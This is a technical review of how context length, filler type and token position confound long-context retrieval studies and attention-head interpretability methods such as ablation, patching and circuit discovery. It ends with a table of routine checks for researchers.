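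In the experiment, loss was the drop in the correct code's log-probability compared with a short prompt containing only the evidence and the question. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 nats with visible neutral numbers, 1.20 with the same numbers masked, and 4.76 with competing statements. The correct code therefore kept 99.6%, 30% and less than 1% of its short-prompt probability, respectively.

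Liu tested the other four models at lengths up to 4,000 tokens, and neutral filler also did little harm to three of them. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, which lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens and answered 91% of the questions correctly. All five models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and Liu used only one synthetic task, so the result may not apply to larger models or harder questions.

Because the nouns in the competing filler are random, some of its statements give the river a different code. Nothing in the text indicates which code is correct, so even a reader that found every statement about the river would have to guess. With $n$ rival codes, an even guess gives the correct one a probability of $1/(n+1)$, which is a loss of $\log(n+1)$. The table compares this with the losses Liu measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

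| Rival codes | Measured loss | Loss from an even guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

Much of the loss could therefore come from a question with several equally good answers, and overconfidence could account for the rest. A model that gave 93% of its probability to one of two codes, chosen at random, would have an average loss of 1.37 nats.

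The number of rival codes also grows with length, from an average of 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768. Guessing evenly among that many codes would account for about 3.9 of the 4.76 nats. A study that compared only competing texts of different lengths could easily attribute the effect of the extra rival codes to length.

Texts without rivals show the effect of the shared sentence format alone. Their average loss at lengths up to 2,048 tokens was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats, depending on the model. Every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so the experiment doesn't show whether the format alone does more harm in longer texts.

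### Attention on the evidence

Liu also tested whether attention predicts the loss. For each configuration, Liu selected the eight heads that attend most to the evidence in the short prompt, then averaged their attention from the final query token to the evidence in the longer texts. Across 126,473 trials with texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this average explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

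Length varied only fourfold in these trials, which limits how much it could explain. But the result was similar between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention explained 32% of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and length 2%.

This is good evidence that attention on the evidence is a better predictor than length in this task. It doesn't show that losing attention causes the errors, because Liu didn't intervene on attention. A rival statement could both draw attention away from the evidence and supply a wrong answer through other heads. In texts without rivals, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, although the losses there were small, so there was little to explain.

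Selecting heads in the short prompt avoids choosing them because they fit the long-text results, but it would miss a head that attends to the evidence only at long distances. Liu also didn't exclude attention sinks, so the average could fall without any competition from the filler.

### Competition without rival answers

In other replacement experiments, only one answer is valid. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, gave models 300 records totaling about 20,000 tokens and asked about one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated filler. When the other records had the same format but described different entities, its accuracy fell to 88.9%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 2.8 to 22.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 100%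 to 96.7%, not a significant change. A shared format alone can therefore cause errors in a longer text, though far fewer than Liu's rival codes did.

As in the needle test, a longer text is more likely to contain a strong competitor by chance. If the competing scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ scores grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Ghaffari and colleagues prove that the evidence's score must grow at about this rate to keep accuracy high. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 competitors raises the formula's value by only about a fifth. Real scores are correlated, so the formula is only a guide.

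*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used real passages as filler and removed any that contained the answer. Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions when it saw only the correct passage. Adding the 19 passages that a keyword search ranked as most relevant lowered this to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of those with less relevant passages of the same length raised it to 30.5%. Competition from relevant passages therefore accounts for at least 6 of the 28 percentage points lost. The other 22 could come from the four highly relevant passages that remained, from the less relevant ones, or from length.

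Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) connected this kind of competition to attention heads in *The First Drop of Ink*. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with varying proportions of "hard" distractors, which were on the question's topic but didn't contain the answer. Accuracy usually fell most steeply as the proportion of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%. In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the pre-softmax attention scores of hard distractors were about 2 to 3 below those of the correct passage, while those of repeated filler sentences were 7 to 10 below. Hard distractors scored 5.83 higher than filler on average, and at that gap one hard token adds as much to the softmax denominator as about 340 filler tokens. If a tenth of the added text is hard distractors and the rest is filler, the distractors account for about 97% of what that text adds to the denominator.

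Shortening the context still helped when it contained many hard distractors. Gao and colleagues kept about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors and removed only random Wikipedia passages, cutting the context from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. Accuracy improved about as much as when they removed hard distractors from a context that had started with far more of them. This is evidence that irrelevant text is not always harmless. Prefix size may not be the cause, however, because the random passages may have competed more than the repeated sentences did, and removing them also brought the correct passage closer to the question on average.

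Shortening a context can also delete the evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared cutting out the middle of a text with removing only material that the answer didn't need. On two benchmarks, cutting the middle deleted the answer in the vast majority of samples and significantly reduced the accuracy of all four models tested. The selective method did not reduce accuracy.

### Masked filler

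Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, removed competition from the filler by masking it. They placed up to 30,000 masked tokens between the evidence and the question, so the model could attend only to the original short prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, 30,000 masked | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, 30,000 masked |
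|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

They concluded that length alone hurts performance. Liu reproduced the effect on 1,000 MMLU questions, where two other models lost 11 to 18 percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

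Masking the filler doesn't add any tokens that the model can read. Liu implemented it by deleting the filler and advancing the later position indices by the same amount, and confirmed on Llama that this matched an explicit mask. The masked prompt is therefore the short prompt with a gap in its position indices. Since the prefix is no larger, masking can't be used to test the effect of a larger prefix.

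In ordinary training, a query can attend to its own token and every earlier one, so its keys are at distances 0, 1, 2 and so on without a gap. With 30,000 masked tokens directly before the question, the question's tenth token has keys at distances 0 to 9 and then none until 30,010, a pattern that doesn't occur in ordinary training.

Long distances are also rare in training. A 64,000-token document contains about 64,000 pairs of tokens at a distance of 1 but only one pair at the greatest distance (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention*). But rarity alone can't explain Liu's result, because the visible filler put the evidence just as far from the question as the masked filler did. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 99% of questions correctly with visible neutral filler and 48% to 54% with the same filler masked.

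### Shifted indices and gaps

Shifting the indices without adding any text separates the effect of a gap from that of a later position. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) shifted every position in a sentence equally and found that models with absolute encodings performed poorly. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) extended the test to 33 models and found that shifting every index by 256 lowered the accuracy of those with learned absolute encodings by 13 to 52 percentage points. Models with rotary encodings, or others that depend only on distance, changed almost none of their answers.

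Shifting only the later part of the prompt gave different results. A gap of 64 positions, with no added tokens, changed accuracy by up to 44 percentage points. Among the rotary models, the change was significant in 63 of 64 combinations of model and gap size. These models were trained on texts far longer than 64 tokens, so a break in the sequence of positions can reduce accuracy even when the distances between tokens are familiar.

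Lower numerical precision can distort this test. In a 16-bit format, models that subtract a penalty proportional to distance lost 28 to 36 percentage points when every position index moved by 1,024, although their attention weights should have stayed the same. The paper attributes this to rounding errors that grow with the index.

Models that select which tokens each query attends to usually keep the tokens' original indices. Their training therefore includes gaps between positions, so masked filler may harm them less. Zhu and colleagues instead renumber the selected tokens consecutively, which shortens distances and bounds them by the number of keys. At 256,000 tokens, a model trained with this numbering scored 21 points higher on a long-context benchmark than one that switched to it only after training.

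### Whitespace and other visible filler

Du and colleagues also tested visible filler, including whitespace, which they expected to distract the least. Placing 30,000 whitespace tokens before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question, still lowered accuracy by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral. The distance between evidence and question therefore can't be the only cause, but whitespace may lower accuracy for reasons other than the length it adds.

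Liu compared several fillers on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 59.1% without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it was 57.5% with visible neutral filler, 53.9% with the filler masked, and 36.0% with whitespace. If whitespace had been the only visible filler, the experiment would have greatly overstated how much length reduces accuracy.

Repetition of a single token may partly explain the drop on MMLU. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the neurons that help turn the first token into an attention sink also respond strongly to repeated tokens. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector, so the first attention layer produces nearly the same output for a long run of one token as for that token alone. A block of whitespace could therefore contain many tokens that resemble attention sinks. Nobody has shown that this caused the drop,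 but measuring how much attention the whitespace receives would be a simple first test.

Du and colleagues also used essays as filler. Essays don't resemble the exam questions or offer rival answers, so these results are harder to dismiss. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the full question and evidence for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Liu's comparison of visible neutral filler on MMLU stops at 4,096 tokens, so it doesn't explain this loss. Longer prompts may impair reasoning in ways that don't show up when the task is to find a four-digit code.

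## Ablation and patching when position varies

Ablation and patching test what a head contributes, which attention weights alone can't show. But both experiments change a head's output at particular token positions, so the result depends on which positions the researcher chooses and what replaces the output. For example, the ablation of the heads that seemed to resolve ambiguous nouns used only sentences where the cue came one token before the noun, so it couldn't show whether the heads responded to the cue's meaning or its position.

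### Matching tokens between two prompts

To patch between two prompts, the researcher has to decide which tokens correspond. "The war lasted from" and "The Black Plague lasted from" have the same structure, but if each word is one token, the third token is "lasted" in the first and "Plague" in the second. Copying a head's output at position 3 from the second prompt into the first would replace the output for a verb with the output for a noun. This mismatch might change the model's answer even if the head plays no role in the task.

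The simplest solution is to use prompts that match token for token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives each corrupted prompt the same number of tokens as the original. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how models use parts of drug names, replaces real names with invented ones and keeps only sets of prompts in which both the names and the full prompts have equal token counts. After a further filter for a measurable effect, 168 sets remain. Strict matching limits the conclusion to names that the tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens.

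*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps prompts of unequal length. Its prompts offer rewards after different delays, and some amounts and delays take more tokens than others. The method finds the section headings, option labels, amounts and times in both prompts, then matches the tokens between these markers proportionally. For example, the second token of a six-token stretch corresponds to the third token of a nine-token stretch. This aligns each section with the same section in the other prompt, although two matched tokens may still serve different functions within it.

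Matching tokens by content can still leave the two runs different in length. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) placed a learned prefix of $m$ vectors before a logic problem, which changed the model's judgments. It then copied activations from token $i$ in the run without the prefix to token $i+m$ in the run with it. In one group of 24 cases on a Gemma model, copying the activations for all the prompt's own tokens reversed 79% of the change in score, while copying only those for the answer token reversed 1%. But each token in the run without the prefix had $m$ fewer vectors before it, so copying its activations would undo any effect of the added length as well as the effect of the prefix's content. A comparison run with a neutral prefix of $m$ vectors would separate the two.

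In a causal model, if two prompts are identical up to some token, every activation before that token is identical too, so patching there must change nothing. A nonzero effect at such a position would point to an error in the code or in how the prompts were aligned. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found estimated effects of exactly zero at the 17 positions before its prompts diverged, in all 75 runs.

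Even with perfect alignment, a successful patch may carry position information. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a control that takes the activation from a prompt with the same rule and number of examples but different tokens. If the patch still restores the answer, it must carry something other than the particular tokens, which could be the rule or the layout, since the prompts share both. Patching from a prompt with the same layout but a different rule would help distinguish the two.

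### A head that helps at one position and hurts at another

A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose it gives "Mary" a logit 3 higher than "John". (A logit is a token's score before the softmax that produces the model's predictions.) Suppose also that one head marks the name as a repeat at the second "John", which raises Mary's advantage by 2, and copies "John" toward the output at the last token, which lowers Mary's advantage by 2.

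| Positions ablated | Advantage of "Mary" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| Second "John" | 1 | −2 |
| Last token | 5 | +2 |
| Both | 3 | 0 |

The average effect over the two positions is zero. If the effects are additive, ablating the head everywhere also changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only that ablation would conclude that the head was irrelevant.

Summing over positions can also make a head look too important. If ablating a second head lowers Mary's advantage by 0.2 at each of the sentence's 14 tokens, its total effect is 2.8, which would rank it above a head with an effect of 2 at a single decisive token. The ranking would also depend on prompt length, because the second head's total would grow by 0.2 with each additional token.

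In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They estimated the effect on the answer of each "edge", a connection from one component's output to another's input. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges twice, once after adding positive and negative effects across positions and once after adding their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they repeated one ranking method on different subsets of the data.

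To measure the opposite problem, they compared each edge's summed absolute effect with its largest effect at any one position. The lists of most important edges under these two measures differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for different subsets of the data. Ignoring position therefore changes which edges look most important considerably more than sampling noise does.

Summing effects over positions can matter less for other questions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that positive and negative effects at different positions canceled 7% to 13% of the total absolute effect in five models. But its main comparison, between the circuits for different groups of inputs, hardly changed. The similarity between groups was 0.948 to 0.987 with effects summed over positions and 0.949 to 0.982 with positions kept separate.

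### Which positions supply the mean

In mean ablation, the researcher can average a head's output over all tokens or separately at each position. This choice can determine the result for a head that responds to position.

Suppose a head's output doesn't depend on the words, and the head writes only the current position number along one direction, so its output is 1 at the first token and 10 at the tenth. Over ten-token prompts, the average across all positions is 5.5. Replacing the head's output with 5.5 changes it by 4.5 at the last token, which will affect the answer if later layers use the position number. The average at the tenth position alone is 10, so replacing the output there with that average changes nothing.

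Both results are correct. Ablation with the overall average tests whether the model depends on the head's positional information, along with anything else the head provides. Ablation with a separate average at each position tests only whether the model depends on what varies between prompts at that position. A study that uses the second method on prompts of one length can't detect this head's contribution, however much the model depends on it.

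Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) faced this choice in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which introduced the task with Mary and John. The same position could hold a verb in one of their 15 sentence templates and a conjunction in another, so they averaged each head's output separately for each template. They also used only single-token names, places and objects so that positions lined up. Averaging this way preserves the grammatical information at each position. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, because averages over sentences that all repeated a name would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, which the model needs for the task.

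When prompts differ in length, no single numbering of positions matches both the positions and the tokens' roles. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares arithmetic problems written as symbols, text and code, and counts positions back from the final token before averaging. This matches the tokens where the models produce their answers. But if an average includes a 6-token prompt and a 12-token prompt, the position-counting head writes 6 at the end of one and 12 at the end of the other, so the average of 9 is wrong for both. Counting from the start would match the positions but mix up the tokens' roles. Averaging only over prompts of the same format and length avoids both errors, if there are enough of them.

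Another option is to average by role. *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) divides each prompt into six parts, including the image, the question and the final token, and computes average outputs for each part. This works for questions of any length. But if all the image tokens share one average, ablation removes information about each token's location in the image as well as what the image shows there.

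Researchers also have to choose where to ablate. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that some circuits specify token positions as well as components. Researchers testing such a circuit can ablate everything outside it or leave its components running at all positions. Suppose a circuit contains the toy head only at the second "John". Ablating the head elsewhere raises Mary's advantage to 5, so the circuit outperforms the full model. Leaving the head active everywhere keeps it at 3.

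*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses a more lenient test. It replaces the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages, except at essential tokens such as the object, the box's label and the last token, where those heads still work normally. Good performance would show that these heads aren't needed at other tokens, but they could still be contributing at the essential ones.

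### Circuits that keep positions separate

Haklay and colleagues developed a method that scores each edge separately at each position. For a head's output $z$, they estimate the effect of a patch on the measure of performance $M$ as

$$(z^* - z)\cdot\nabla_z M ,$$

where $z^*$ is the head's output after the patch and the gradient $\nabla_z M$ gives the sensitivity of $M$ to small changes in that output. To find out which earlier tokens a head depends on, they patch one query, key or value at a time and recalculate $z^*$. Patching a key changes its score and therefore, through the softmax, all of that query's attention weights. The estimate takes this into account, but it is still a linear approximation.

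To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labeled spans, which they call a schema. The label "subject" covers both "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the longer "Black Plague" in another prompt. The method adds up the effects of all edges between the tokens of two spans, then averages over prompts. To test the resulting circuit on a prompt, it converts the spans back into that prompt's tokens.

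The method still sums effects within spans, so they can cancel there. Longer spans also have more edges between them, so their totals can be larger even when each edge has the same effect. Two single-token spans have one pair of tokens between them, while a two-token span and a three-token span have six. If every pair had an effect of 0.1, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.6. Putting important tokens in their own spans reduces this problem.

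The position-aware circuits matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. When GPT-2 small had to complete a year with a later one, as in the example about the war, they used several orders of magnitude fewer edges at similar accuracy. Results on the indirect-object task and on a test of gender bias, which included Llama-3-8B, also favored the position-aware circuits. Part of the reduction occurs because a method that ignores position has to include an edge at every token or leave it out entirely. But a circuit that identifies the few tokens where an edge matters is also a more precise explanation.

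Haklay and colleagues automated the labeling with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the year task, Claude at first put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. When also given the tokens that most influenced GPT-2's answers, Claude made the same split as the humans. The resulting circuits were about as accurate as those from human schemas, and sometimes better.

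A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt. If the order varies, researchers can find the important heads for each order separately and compare the lists. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* does this for Llama models by placing a multiple-choice question either before or after the options. One proposed mechanism marks an option as correct at its last token, but a causal model can't do this when the question comes after the options. In all three combinations of model and subject, nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects on the answer with either order. The models therefore probably rely mainly on some other mechanism in both orders, although the comparison omits heads that affect the answer only through other heads.

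### Separating a name from its position

Wang and colleagues used patching to separate information about position from information about a name. They found 26 heads that perform most of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. These are 18% of the model's heads but account for only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, because each head matters at only a few tokens.

In the sentence about Mary and John, some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four others, called S-inhibition heads, pass this information to the last token. There, name movers attend to the earlier names and copy one to the output, and the information from the S-inhibition heads reduces their attention to "John". It could reduce attention to the name "John" wherever it appears, or to the position of the first "John" whatever name is there.

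To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition head outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the names with random ones, while keeping the pattern of repetition, preserved only the position information. Swapping the first two names preserved the name to avoid but reversed the position. Combining such changes gave six versions, and the table shows the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit for each.

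| Information about the name | Information about position | Measured advantage | Estimate from formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Random | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Reversed | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Original | Reversed | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Random | Reversed | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The estimates come from the formula

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T .$$

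$P$ is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed one. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. Reversing the position alone makes the model rank the wrong name above the right one, while reversing the name alone leaves the right name ahead by a smaller margin.

The position information comes mostly from earlier heads, including induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the drop in performance was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. In this task, the induction heads supply a location rather than predict the next token, so their sensitivity to position is part of their function.

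Prompt length could still have contributed, since GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position. As a control, Wang and colleagues patched from sentences with longer beginnings but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The average advantage was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 afterward, so the information doesn't seem to depend on absolute position. They suspect it encodes the distance between the two occurrences. With only two names in the first clause, it could also encode whether the repeated name came first or second. The longer beginnings change neither the distance nor the order of the names.

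A head's role in one set of templates may not hold elsewhere. Other researchers had labeled a head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head based on its role in the same task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found similar limits for heads that influence whether a model repeats a false statement. The original prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the intervention changed how strongly a few heads attended from the last token to "Google". This didn't work for subjects that were rare in the original dataset. Rewriting the second sentence as a question, so that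 it no longer repeated the first word for word, also made the model much less likely to answer "Google". The question also changes the distance to "Google", so the comparison doesn't show whether the distance or the missing repetition mattered more.

### Short lists that made retrieval look positional

Position can also seem more important than it is. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to find the name that belongs with "pie". Earlier studies concluded that models do this by position, working out that "pie" is in the second group and then retrieving the name from that group. The strongest evidence came from prompts with two or three groups, but this mechanism predicted the model's behavior less well in a study with seven groups.

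Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups and tested for two further mechanisms. A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its group. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier part of the model has already found. They designed pairs of prompts in which each mechanism would lead to a different answer:

| | Groups in order | Question | Correct answer |
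|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second prompt | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the last token's internal vector from the second prompt into the original one, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector contains "second group", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original prompt. If it contains "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie", and if the patch has no effect, the answer should still be "tea". Each of these four answers needs its own group, so a single pair of prompts with only two or three groups couldn't distinguish them all.

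With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the predicted position, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms, by contrast, pointed to specific groups. The positional account looked complete on short lists because a list of two or three groups has at most one middle group.

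The order of words within a group affects which of the other mechanisms the model uses. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes first, so the causal mask prevents it from receiving information about "tea". The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by finding a name that carries information about tea. It relies more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first in its group, and more on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last.

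The copied vector might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. So at the usual layer, the vector must have contained something the model could use only if the answer was in the text.

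They then modeled the score of each group $i$ as a sum of three terms:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R] .$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. Each bracket equals 1 for the group its mechanism points to and 0 for every other group. The weights $w_L$ and $w_R$ can also vary with the group. The table shows how closely different versions matched the predictions of Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

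| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
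| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the full formula with a version that puts all the probability on one group, which they treat as the prevailing view. That version does worse than giving every group the same probability, partly because a confident prediction that misses by one group scores badly on this measure. The bell curve alone is a fairer comparison and reaches 0.69 to 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from allowing the position to be imprecise. The other two mechanisms account for the rest.

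More groups also make a prompt longer, so length could have caused the change. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added sentences such as "this is a known fact" to prompts with 3 to 19 groups until they were as long as the prompts with 20. The padding changed the results little, so the number of groups was the main cause over this range of lengths.

Much longer padding, with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise, especially in the first half of the text. The filler increases both prefix size and the distances between groups, so this test doesn't show which caused the change.

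The three-mechanism result held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Because the experiments patched a token's whole internal vector, they don't show which heads carry out each mechanism. Still, if a study of two-group prompts labeled a head as retrieving by position, researchers would need to test that head on longer lists before applying the label to retrieval in general.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

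In the list experiments, the way a patch changed the answer showed what information the patch carried. Without suitable controls, a patch can change the answer for less specific reasons. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads that seemed to matter for particular computations, such as adding or subtracting hours from a clock time. Ablating five heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the correct time by 1.875 nats, but lowered that of correct answers to other kinds of question by at most 0.486 nats.

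The leading head of the five was L0H0, in the first layer. Quirke ablated it at every token, then restored its original output at some of them. Restoring it in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%. The head evidently contributes while the model processes the question. But Quirke restored output from the same prompt at the same positions, so the repair would work whether the model needed information about addition, the particular hours or the layout of the question.

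Quirke then patched the head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. If the output carried the instruction to add, the answer to the addition prompt should have become more likely. Its log-probability rose by 1.209 nats, making the answer about 3.4 times as likely. As a control, Quirke patched from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target but differed in wording or other context. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats, even though there was no different operation to transfer.

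The control had a larger effect, which shows that the patch transferred broad context from the source prompt rather than addition specifically. The patch also raised the scores of other candidate answers, including some that were impossible or in the wrong format. One plausible reason is that a first-layer head reads vectors that contain only individual tokens and their positions, so its output may mostly reflect which words and numbers are in the prompt.

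Quirke matched the prompts for template, candidate answers, answer format and target token position, but didn't test length separately, so this result is not evidence of a length effect. The matching makes a simple misalignment less likely, but it doesn't show which part of the context caused the rise.

Another control uses source and target prompts that have the same answer but require different computations, which tests whether the patch merely makes a familiar answer more likely. A further control gives the target prompt its own original activation, which should change nothing. Quirke's main comparison classed eight heads or groups of heads as working mainly at prompt positions, and none of them passed the transfer test. In Llama-3-8B, for example, restoring one head repaired all of the ablation damage on questions about digits, but moving its output to another prompt changed the source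 answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the information is absent. Quirke raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 with a known task vector when the prompt left the task unspecified, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Patching from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt also conflicts with what the prompt asks for, so a head could carry information about the operation that isn't strong enough to override the question.

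## Routine checks for length and position

Quirke's transfer tests needed carefully matched prompts and a separate control for each intervention. Many effects of length and position are visible before any such test, in a table of token counts or a simple plot. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort.

| Check | Claims that need it | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
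| Report lengths and positions in each condition | Any comparison between two sets of texts | The two sets barely overlap | Differences in wording, topic or layout |
| Plot the head's score against length and position | Any claim based on an average score | One curve fits both conditions | Effects smaller than the scatter |
| Compare with even, fixed-offset and position-only predictions | Claims that a head selects tokens by content | A prediction scores about as well as the head | Which kind of content matters |
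| Match or stratify | Claims about differences between existing texts | The gap disappears at equal length | Anything else that differs between the texts |
| Vary length and position separately | Claims that a head works at any length or distance | The score follows length or distance | Lengths and layouts outside the tested range |
| Ablate or patch, with matched heads and positions | Claims that the model uses the head | Comparison heads have the same effect | The head's role in other tasks |

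Suppose a researcher looking for a head that detects contradictions compares 200 contradictory prompts, such as one that gives a shop's opening time first as nine and later as ten, with 200 consistent prompts. At the last token, one head's attention entropy is 0.69 nats higher on the contradictory prompts. The researcher labels it a contradiction detector, reasoning that it may attend more widely to compare conflicting statements.

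### Token counts, plots and simple predictions

Every contradictory prompt has 120 tokens and every consistent one has 60. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of log 120, or 4.79 nats, on the first set and log 60, or 4.09 nats, on the second. The difference of log 2, or 0.69 nats, is the entire effect, which would disappear if the prompts were the same length.

Real data can be almost as unbalanced. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines heads that researchers might select for separating fair from unfair responses. The unfair responses averaged 25.2 tokens and the fair ones 49.0, and length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.835. This selection method would therefore pick out any head whose activity changes with response length.

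Prompt lengths should be reported as a histogram as well as an average, because two sets with the same average length can still differ in entropy. Suppose every contradictory prompt has 120 tokens, while half of the consistent ones have 30 and half have 210. Both sets average 120 tokens, but a head that attends equally to every token has an average entropy of 4.79 nats on the first and 4.37 on the second. The 0.41-nat gap arises because the head's entropy rises with the logarithm of length. Histograms are also needed for the positions of the measured token and the relevant evidence, and for the distance between them.

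The original data form only two clusters when entropy is plotted against length, at 60 and 120 tokens. To see how entropy varies with length more generally, the researcher can run the head on a hundred ordinary texts of 30 to 200 tokens, which need no labels. The even head's entropies on these texts follow a single logarithmic curve that passes through both clusters. If the contradictory prompts fell well off the curve, length alone would not explain their entropy.

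The next step is to compare the head with simple predictions. The even head already provides one for entropy. If the researcher instead measures attention from "ten" back to "nine", which is always 40 tokens earlier, the fixed-offset prediction comes from a head that always attends 40 tokens back. The position-only prediction is the average weight the head gives to each distance on unrelated texts. A contradiction detector should attend to "nine" more than all of these predict.

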